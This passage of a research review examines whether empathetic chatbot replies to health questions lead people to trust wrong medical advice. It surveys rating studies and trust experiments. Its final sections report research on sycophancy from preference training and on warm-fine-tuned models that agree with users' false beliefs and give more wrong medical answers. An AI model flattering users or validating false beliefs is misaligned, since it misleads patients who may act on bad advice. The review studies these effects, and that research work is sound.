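| Health questions on Reddit | Volunteer physicians | 1.91 |
| Outpatient reception queries | Reception nurses | 0.79 |
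| Messages to an internal medicine service | Physicians, nurses and other staff | 0.48 |
| Questions about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Dermatology questions | Dermatologists | −0.99 |

The Reddit result in the table comes from the study by Ayers and colleagues, the best known in the field. Its effect is the second largest of the 13 and more than twice the average.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) found a similar average, 1.02, in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, but they pooled only four studies. They also describe a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease in which ChatGPT and the gastroenterologists scored almost the same for empathy, averaging 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5. Richter and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have written fairly empathetic replies, which left the chatbot little room to do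 better.

### Who readers think wrote the reply

Most of these studies didn't tell raters who wrote each reply, but people who use ChatGPT know they are talking to a chatbot. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall tested how much this knowledge matters by varying the actual author and the stated author separately. They reused 65 questions from the 2023 study, along with the physician and chatbot replies to each. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply, imagined having asked the question, and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

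| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Empathy ratings depended more on the text of a reply than on who was named as its author. On average, chatbot text scored about 1.0 point higher than physician text, while naming a physician as the author added only 0.3 points. Chatbot replies still scored higher than physician replies when readers knew who had written each. The named author had relatively more influence on trust ratings, making a difference of about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.8 for the text.

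Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people judge the same message differently depending on who they think sent it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants were shown AI-written messages of support that were attributed either to a human or to an AI. They found the same message more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had sent it. They also rated a supposedly human message lower if they believed that AI had helped with it. The effect came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care, so telling patients that a chatbot is an AI may lower its perceived empathy less if it only paraphrases their worry than if it says it feels for them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cautions that these studies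 of emotional support may not apply to medical consultations.

Chatbot replies sometimes keep their advantage in empathy ratings even when raters know that AI wrote them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people, who read about someone's experience and compared responses to it. They rated the AI's responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when told who had written each one. But Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online support chats in which the advantage of AI-assisted replies disappeared once users learned where the replies came from. The results may differ because people find it easier to appreciate an AI's compassion toward someone else than to take comfort from it themselves.

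In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants, including 196 American undergraduates, chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. They tended to pick the human, even though they rated the AI's responses more favourably. High ratings therefore don't mean that people would choose a chatbot. The result is also some evidence against the idea that empathetic wording alone makes people dependent on chatbots. But in the experiment a sympathetic human was always available for free, unlike for someone who is awake and worried at three in the morning.

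### What makes a reply read as empathetic

The simplest explanation for the chatbots' high scores is that they write more. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. A Quartz article states flatly that the chatbot's advantage came from this difference. Length seems to help. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, evaluators preferred the chatbot 62.0% of the time, down from 78.6% overall. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also reports that longer responses get higher compassion ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, full-length ChatGPT replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but brief ones did not.

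But length can't fully explain the difference, because even the longest physician replies usually scored lower than the chatbots'. *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa et al., 2024) controlled for length across 200 questions, and the oncology physicians who rated the replies still rated all three chatbots more empathetic.

Ruben and colleagues looked for other features that matter by having eleven research assistants score each reply for 13 features on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The assistants did not know that any of the replies came from a chatbot.

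| Feature | Chatbot | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Personalised, shows active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Praises the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 |

The chatbot's replies had more of every feature that one would expect to sound kind. The largest difference between the chatbot's and physicians' replies was in how hurried they seemed, followed by encouraging follow-up and collaborative language. Openly emotional features differed less, and praise was rare in both sets.

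The researchers then tested which groups of features were associated with higher empathy ratings from the online participants. Validation, reassurance, listening and praise tended to occur together, and as a group they predicted higher ratings for both chatbot and physician replies. An unhurried, collaborative manner also predicted higher ratings for the chatbot. Structure made a difference only in physician replies, where it tended to occur with encouraging follow-up. The features explained 62% of the variation in ratings of physician replies but only 22% of the variation in ratings of chatbot replies.

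More recent chatbots do not necessarily put a larger share of emotion into their replies than physicians do. In May 2025, Burns, Bice and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions from iCliniq, a website where people can pay to consult a physician (*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, 2026). Two of the researchers classified each sentence of the replies by emotion. Neutral information was the most common category in all 100 physician replies and in 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. Compassion was the next most common in 57 physician replies, 80 from ChatGPT and 51 from Gemini.

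Burns and colleagues conclude that the proportion of compassionate content did not differ significantly between the chatbots' and physicians' replies. However, they left 13 questions out of the main comparison because the physicians' replies contained no emotion, which probably made the physicians look more compassionate than they were. The wording differed more clearly. Physicians typically wrote "I understand your concern", while chatbots named the feeling, as in "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated." The chatbots' replies were also harder to read. Gemini's averaged 889 words at an eleventh-grade reading level, well above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials.

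Burns and colleagues noticed that the chatbots followed a formula, opening by acknowledging the person's situation and closing with a summary and another emotional appeal. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar formula in replies to Reddit posts that sought emotional support, most of which were probably not medical questions. They defined ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, giving advice and sharing a similar experience, and recorded the order in which they appeared in each reply.

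The model usually begins by paraphrasing the problem and validating the feeling, sometimes after an expression of sympathy such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". It then gives advice and information tied to the person's situation. Then it alternates between encouragement or further validation and more advice. This template matched 83% to 90% of replies from three models, compared with 40% of replies by hired writers with a background in psychology. The template came from those same replies, so a second sample was a fairer test. In that sample, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from three newer models but only 6% of popular Reddit comments. Many of the Reddit commenters described their own experiences, which the template doesn't include.

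In the first sample, readers rated the three models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and the human writers' replies 3.71. Two of the models also wrote much less than the humans, averaging 147 and 166 words against 234, which is further evidence that length does not fully explain the higher ratings.

If a chatbot validates nearly everyone's feelings in its first few lines, a patient can't tell from the validation whether the chatbot has understood the problem.

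### Raters, scales and volunteer doctors

In the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters were clinicians, students, members of the public, or patients standing in for the person who had asked. None of them rated a reply to their own question, and they had nothing at stake. Howcroft and colleagues note that professionals and the people receiving care often judge empathy differently.

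Studies of patients have had mixed results. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, found that people with cancer rated chatbot replies as more empathetic than physicians'. But in another cancer study, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel gave chatbot and physician replies to educational messages the same median empathy score, 4 out of 5, and physicians scored slightly higher overall. In interviews for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, breast and prostate cancer survivors who had used chatbots to look for health information named a lack of empathy as one of their main complaints, although several didn't want empathy from a chatbot.

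Fourteen of the 15 studies also used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. One study asked raters "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", so its scores can't distinguish empathy from a pleasant tone. Only the multiple sclerosis study used a validated questionnaire, and it found the smallest of the positive effects, a ChatGPT advantage of 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The small effect can't be attributed entirely to the questionnaire, because the study also used only four questions and an older model, but it is a reason to doubt the larger figures.

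The physicians in the Reddit studies were a weak comparison because they were answering strangers for free, without medical records or a prior relationship. Physicians on iCliniq wrote 194 words on average, nearly four times as many as those on Reddit, so the short Reddit replies probably reflect the forum more than the profession. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 15 studies. The internal medicine study found a difference of 0.48, and in one of the dermatology studies the doctors were rated higher by 0.99. Both results are less favourable to the chatbot than the average. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a patient's own doctor would compare better with a chatbot than a volunteer on Reddit does.

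Rating a single reply also puts a doctor who needs more information at a disadvantage. Burns and colleagues observed that physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, whereas the chatbots nearly always answered straight away. Asking questions is often better medicine, and checking one's understanding with the patient is part of clinical empathy, but raters who never see the next message give it little credit. When evaluators in the bowel disease study read excerpts from longer consultations, they rated ChatGPT as less empathetic than the gastroenterologists. Richter and colleagues report that the researchers who ran that study suggest ChatGPT may lack awareness of the situation in a back-and-forth exchange.

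### From perceived empathy to trust

These ratings are relevant only to the first step of the empathy trap, in which caring language suggests goodwill. Readers find chatbots' language caring, often more so than a doctor's, but an empathy score doesn't measure whether they then act on wrong advice.

The trust ratings collected by Ruben and colleagues come closest to measuring overtrust. Trust rose and fell with empathy across all four combinations of actual and stated author. However, readers also thought the chatbot's replies were of higher quality, which could explain why they trusted them more. The researchers did not check which replies were medically correct, so the additional trust may have been deserved. The evaluators in the 2023 study would probably have thought it was, since they rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies as good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.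 But they did not assess accuracy separately, and a sympathetic tone may have improved their opinion of the content.

In one exchange from that study, a runner who had hit his or her head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician replied with only a list of warning signs and an instruction to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The three evaluators, all health professionals, preferred the chatbot's reply, even though they rated it slightly lower for quality than the physician's (4.33 against 4.67). They rated it much higher for empathy. This is a single case, and the chatbot's advice was also sound.

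Patients may find it harder than physicians to judge the content of a reply. Richter and colleagues describe a German study in which physicians marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, while patients rated the same answers as highly useful. ChatGPT gave fewer harmful answers than the human experts. The study didn't vary the tone of ChatGPT's answers, so it can't show that empathy misled the patients.

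Patients do not trust every chatbot reply. The patient panel that judged the cancer messages found the chatbot and the physicians about equally trustworthy in their replies to educational messages. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot as slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy in 49% of evaluations, compared with 7% for the physicians. The panel also found the chatbot's replies to these messages much less complete, which may explain the distrust.

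## Experiments on whether a warm manner increases trust in wrong advice

To show that a caring manner causes overtrust, researchers have to give people wrong advice in more than one manner and compare how many believe it. Few experiments do this, and their results seem to conflict, largely because they vary different features of a chatbot's replies but call them all "tone".

Real chatbot replies mix confidence, a conversational style, friendliness and expressions of feeling, but an experiment that mixes them can't show which one people respond to. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is heartburn. "This is heartburn" is more confident than "This could be heartburn". Greeting him and mentioning the curry he described earlier would make the reply more conversational. "Great question!" and a smiling emoji would make it warmer, in the sense of friendlier. "I hate to think how scared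 you must be" expresses feeling. The diagnosis is the same each time, and only the expression of feeling is clearly simulated empathy.

### Conversational style

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar scripted a health assistant called Aida to make false claims and randomly assigned 477 American adults to eight groups. Each group used either a highly conversational or a plainer Aida, with one of four arrangements for checking what it said. Participants believed that Aida was based on ChatGPT. Each sent it a question from a prepared list and got an answer containing misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

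According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report about the experiment, the conversational version of Aida remembered details from the start of the chat, added greetings and small talk, and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The plainer version had none of these features. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

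People trusted the conversational Aida more, and Liao and Sundar explain this with the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge a device by what they believe about machines in general. Some of these beliefs are positive, such as the assumption that machines are accurate and objective. The "negative machine heuristic" consists of the beliefs that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Aida's conversational features weakened these negative beliefs, and weaker negative beliefs were associated with more trust. According to Век, the same features did not make people think Aida was more accurate or objective.

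Trust can rise even when perceived accuracy does not. A woman who asks about constant tiredness may assume from the start that a computer has its medical facts right, and doubt only that it can apply them to her. A reply that refers to something she said earlier removes that doubt without changing her opinion of its facts, so she becomes less cautious. Her caution would have protected her from Aida, which got its facts wrong, even though the facts were not what she doubted.

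Liao and Sundar assigned people at random, so their experiment is good evidence that the conversational features raised trust. The evidence for their explanation is weaker, because they measured people's beliefs about machines but didn't vary them. Someone who trusted Aida for another reason might afterwards have described it as less mechanical. A higher credibility rating also doesn't show that someone believes the claim. A person who goes from thinking the ginger claim absurd to thinking it doubtful would rate it higher but still be far from giving up chemotherapy.

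All participants received false claims, so the experiment can't show whether the conversational Aida would have gained as much trust for true claims. Aida also never comforted anyone. Remembering what someone said is part of seeming to understand them, but news reports that call Aida a "friendly" chatbot make the result sound more relevant to empathy than it is.

### Warmth

An experiment with both right and wrong answers comes closer to measuring overtrust. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, not health, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, got three right and three wrong. For the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, its answer was a mosquito instead of a tigress in Champawat. Participants could look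 anything up and earned ten pence for each correct answer.

Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", continued with emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, which presumably makes people easier to sway with a friendly manner. They do not report the same effect for right answers, so the warmth seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting. One possible reason is that anyone who looks up a right answer will end up agreeing with it whatever the chatbot's tone, whereas people are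 more likely to accept a wrong answer if they don't look it up.

Two features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. The researchers also excluded people who had copied the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes. They wanted to remove participants who weren't trying, but they may also have removed some of the most trusting ones.

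It is less clear how the result would apply to medicine. Ten pence gives people little reason to be careful, and someone with chest pain has a much stronger one. But that person also has a reason to hope the comforting answer is right, unlike someone answering a quiz about tigers. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment on financial advice, where people do have something to lose. Users trusted an extroverted AI adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

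*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of how much warmth matters compared with other qualities. In the study, 115 people, mostly students, each had 18 interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (understanding what the user felt) and its affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

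| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No significant change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant change | +0.49 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Most of the increase from each came between the minimal and medium levels, and going from medium to maximal warmth did not measurably increase trust. Commercial chatbots are already fairly warm, so making them warmer may increase trust very little, though making them colder might reduce it.

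Kadambi and colleagues detected no difference in how much trust warmth added when the chatbot seemed competent and when it seemed incompetent. If the effects of warmth and competence simply add up, warmth can outweigh a small difference in competence but not a large one. A very warm chatbot of medium competence would get about a quarter of a point more trust than a cold one of maximal competence, but a very warm and incompetent one would get much less trust than the cold, competent chatbot.

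This finding is only partly reassuring, because the researchers produced incompetence by telling the model to be less capable and less coherent, which users could probably notice in the replies. A good chatbot's wrong medical answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. When two answers look equally competent, users can't choose between them on competence, and even a modest effect of warmth could influence their choice. Kadambi and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone accepted a false statement.

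A cold manner might also cause overtrust if it sounds expert. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a friendly health chatbot with a scientific one. Each of 57 participants clicked through a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health, then answered true-or-false questions. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a factual error. The friendly chatbot used emojis, humour and informal language, and said that filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific one cited experts and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic".

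Degachi and colleagues predicted that people would agree more with the scientific chatbot than with the friendly one, because its technical language would make it seem more certain and give them less reason to check it. The empathy trap implies the opposite. With 57 participants and one error each, the experiment was too small to show which prediction is right, and its main findings concern how people used the sources. But it does show that comparing "warm" with "not warm" is too crude, because the friendly chatbot was also less technical and less authoritative, so its warmth could raise trust while its informality lowered it.

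### Expressed feeling

In the experiment with Gemini, cognitive empathy (showing that it understood what a user felt) made the chatbot seem more human and increased people's trust in it. Affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) made it seem more human but did not increase trust. This is compatible with a version of the empathy trap in which people believe a chatbot because it seems to understand them, but it goes against the most intuitive version, in which they believe it because it seems to care. None of the conversations was about a medical problem, where sympathy might matter more.

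Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the disclosure of sensitive information in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. They interviewed 21 American chatbot users, who described empathy as some combination of understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Most thought that caring and resonating with a person's feelings were essential to human empathy, and that AI empathy lacked both. Even so, they said that the chatbots' detailed understanding and helpfulness had led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have.

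These people became less guarded with the chatbot without thinking it cared about them. If belief in advice works the same way, reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings would do little to protect them, because most already know this. However, telling a chatbot about an illness is different from believing what it says about the illness. Cao and colleagues also recruited only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot, so they could not study those who had perceived none.

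In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, 191 American parents and other carers judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. The researchers had the model answer each question in a brief, formal, evidence-based or empathetic style, and each carer compared two styles for each of three questions. Each extra point that carers gave a reply for empathy and warmth, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 48%, compared with 115% for thoroughness and 153% for usefulness.

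Satisfaction is not the same as trust, and each caregiver gave all of these ratings at the same time, so one who liked a reply may have rated it higher on everything. The survey gives better evidence that caregivers disagreed about emotional support. Some valued it, while others found it insincere and thought it made the reply less credible. If the students who talked to Gemini were similarly divided, affective empathy could have raised some students' trust and lowered others', leaving no average effect.

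The survey doesn't show whether either group would have noticed a dangerous answer. It left out questions that require medical knowledge, such as how harmful a reply might be, and caregivers judged only whether a reply seemed accurate.

### Confidence and accuracy

Kerstin Denecke and Elia Gabarron, in *But it sounded confident*, tested whether people could spot bad medical advice. Each of 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot. Five of the chatbot's replies were inaccurate. Some replies sounded confident and others tentative, and seven carried a disclaimer. After each exchange, participants said whether they thought the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, and whether they would follow the advice or seek a second opinion.

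There were three replies for each of five health problems, two of them accurate and one not. The table shows how participants judged them.

| Health problem | Called accurate advice accurate | Called inaccurate advice accurate | Called inaccurate advice inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% | 42% |
| Rash | 76% | 22% | 58% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% | 42% |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% | 77% |
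| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% | 71% |
| Average | 75% | 23% | 58% |

On average, 75% of participants agreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of inaccurate advice. They could clearly tell the two apart, but another 19% gave a neutral answer about the inaccurate advice, so only 58% recognised it as wrong. Only 42% recognised inaccurate advice as wrong when it concerned chest pain or a headache with disturbed vision, both of which can be signs of an emergency.

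Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. Accuracy predicted trust more strongly than any of the participants' characteristics in the statistical model, and their age, health literacy and previous use of chatbots made no significant difference. The model did not include tone, which Denecke and Gabarron tested separately. They found that confident or tentative wording had little influence on trust.

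That finding is weaker than it looks, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. An experiment can't show the effect of a difference in tone that readers don't notice. Other research suggests that confidence matters when people notice it. Degachi and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which a chatbot's assertiveness affected trust, although disclaimers about its limitations did not.

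The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of tone. Five health problems with two options each for accuracy, tone and disclaimers give 40 combinations, of which the study used 15. A fully crossed design would present each wrong reply in both a confident and a tentative version, with and without a disclaimer, and change nothing else. In this study, if the only wrong reply about heartburn was also the only tentative one, it would be impossible to tell whether the error or the tone had made readers trust it less. Everyone also read the replies in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious as they went along.

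Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, using standard medical knowledge. No clinician checked the replies, and nobody compared them with clinical guidelines. Only five replies were labelled inaccurate, so one wrong label would change the average noticeably. For example, if the headache advice labelled inaccurate was defensible, the people who agreed with it were right, and the average falls from 23% for all five replies to 19% for the other four. The study, which they call exploratory, is better evidence that people miss some wrong advice than of how much they miss.

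The headline that tone has little effect doesn't contradict the experiment with Aida, because Denecke and Gabarron compared confident with tentative wording, whereas Liao and Sundar compared a chatty assistant with a plain one. The finding about accuracy is also compatible with the Aida result, since people can trust accurate advice much more than inaccurate advice and still be somewhat more willing to believe inaccurate advice when the chatbot is chatty. Neither study varied sympathy, so neither proves or refutes the empathy trap.

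People without medical training probably judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this with 1,502 American adults. They told participants that the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained for health care, or ChatGPT. In two scenarios, they also varied whether the advice agreed with common sense. All the advice in those scenarios was meant to be accurate, even when it contradicted common sense.

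Participants found advice more credible when they thought it came from the human nurse rather than from either AI. Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. This fit mattered more in the case of a person with chest discomfort than in that of a person trying to lower their cholesterol. For chest discomfort, the common-sense advice was to go to the emergency room, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People were more sceptical of the reassuring answer, even though it was correct.

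This is undertrust, and it suggests that common sense partly protects people against false reassurance about chest pain. The protection would fail where people have no firm expectations, which may be why participants in the other study caught the bad heartburn advice much more often than the bad headache advice. But Landrum and colleagues asked about a fictional patient, and it is easier to tell a stranger to go to the emergency room than to go there oneself. Scott Winters, the pastor suing OpenAI, alleges that he accepted ChatGPT's reassurance even though people around him were telling him to go to hospital.

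The people most sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. Landrum and colleagues cite earlier research linking this kind of scepticism to delaying or avoiding visits to the doctor. The people most willing to believe a medical chatbot may therefore be the least likely to ask a doctor whether it was right. This pattern has nothing to do with the chatbot's manner, which the researchers did not vary, so some overtrust would remain even if every chatbot were brusque.

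### Checking and disclaimers

Liao and Sundar gave some participants no way to check Aida's claims. Others had a checking button, which some had to click before continuing and others could ignore. A final group saw only a cue. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a checking button that didn't work. Both say that merely seeing the cue made little difference. Participants who checked the claims found the information much less credible and trusted Aida less.

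According to Век, checking worked mainly by correcting users' false belief that Aida was accurate. Small talk had changed a different belief, making Aida seem less mechanical. A user could therefore enjoy talking to Aida and still think it was often wrong.

Of the 122 participants who could choose whether to check, 61 did. Comparing these 61 with the rest would exaggerate the benefit of checking if those who checked were more suspicious to begin with. The group that had to click provides better evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random. But even these participants used a verification page that the researchers had set up, and finding a trustworthy answer on the open web is harder.

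People may check a chatbot's advice less often outside an experiment. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what it told them and only 30 had followed its advice, so at least 21 had done neither. Both proportions were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. People have little reason to check advice they have already decided to ignore, so failing to check a chatbot doesn't always mean trusting it.

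In the quiz with the warm chatbot, a browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the particular answer. Some checked regardless of the question and others never did. Those who consulted another AI source were more likely to answer correctly, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so participants who searched would often have found the same mistake.

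Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those with access to an AI checked facts less and did worse than those without one. Searching the web improved their answers, but they still did worse than the group without an AI.

A chatbot's manner may also affect how people check its advice. In the coffee experiment, each reply linked to two sources, one resembling a scientific journal and the other a popular website. The chatbot's persona influenced how often people opened these pages, and its effects on checking and on how risky the chatbot seemed depended on people's health literacy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that some people always check and others never do, because Degachi and colleagues counted every page load. A few people going back and forth between the chat and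 the sources could have produced much of the difference.

A disclaimer requires less of users than a compulsory check, and its effects are less predictable. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers made people more willing to seek a second opinion in some scenarios but not in others. One disclaimer said the chatbot was an AI and could not diagnose, while another told users to consult a health care provider. The study treated all the disclaimers as the same, so it can't show whether the more specific instruction worked better.

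In the caregiver survey, medical disclaimers increased trust when the child's situation was risky and reduced confidence when it was not. A parent whose child has a mild cold may read "consult a doctor" as a sign that the chatbot doesn't know much. When the child might be seriously ill, the same words can make the chatbot seem responsible. The extra trust is harmless if it leads the parent to call a doctor. But if the parent believes the chatbot's advice and doesn't call, the disclaimer has added to the overtrust it was meant to prevent.

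## Tests of whether warmer models give worse medical answers

Most experiments on trust change a chatbot's manner and keep its facts the same. But training a real model to sound warmer may also change the advice it gives. If the model becomes less accurate, users get more wrong answers, in a tone that may make those answers easier to believe.

### How training can reward agreement

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers use human preferences to turn it into an assistant. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the model learns to write answers that this program scores highly. This rewards answers that people like, and people can't always tell which answers are true. If they tend to pick answers that agree with them or calm them down, the model learns to agree and soothe.

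Polite wording differs from this kind of sycophancy because it doesn't require agreement. If a man tells a chatbot that his swollen, sore calf must be a pulled muscle, the chatbot can sympathise and still tell him to get it checked the same day in case it's a clot.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants got advice about a personal conflict from either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. The version in *Science* covers 11 models and three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a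 review of research on chatbots' habits.

The finding shows why a company that trains a model on users' approval might unintentionally make it sycophantic. But none of this concerns medical advice, and a quarrel rarely has a correct answer to compare the model's reply with. People can also say they would use a chatbot again without being emotionally dependent on it.

People's choices in training data support this account less strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of four datasets in which the preferred replies were only slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Its own tests found that the signals in such data are mixed and mostly appropriate. It attributes the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the instructions given to the automated judge that grades a model's answers. If that is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by improving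 those instructions, even if human raters don't change.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite its 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune (further train) five models: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen 32B.

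The rewritten replies were more empathetic and informal, used words like "we" more often, and validated the user more. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. But the training did not separate sympathy from validation, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They reworded the questions as a person might type them, so "a 15-year-old boy presents with" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words instead of picking from a list. The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models', the largest increase in the four tests. The increases in the other three were 8.4 points for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia.

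The researchers also added sentences expressing a user's feeling or wrong belief to the questions. In one example, the user said they were feeling down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, averaged over all the models and tests.

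| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap significantly, while anger and happiness did not. This is worrying because people who ask about their health are often frightened or sad. But these figures combine medical questions with trivia and conspiracy theories, so the effect on medical answers alone could be larger or smaller. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which must come from particular models and kinds of message, since the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points.

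Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

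As the most important control, the researchers trained "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make the three models much less accurate. Instructing the original models to be warm also tended to increase errors, but less consistently than training them to be warm.

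Surprisingly, the models became less accurate after training on rewritten replies that were supposed to be as accurate as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of the rewritten replies, so the rewriting may have introduced errors they didn't find. They suggest two other explanations. People often soften the truth when they are being kind, and a model trained on human writing may do the same. Or earlier preference training may already have taught the model to favor warmth over correctness when the two conflict. Their experiment wasn't designed to test which of these explanations is right.

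### Whether warmth is to blame

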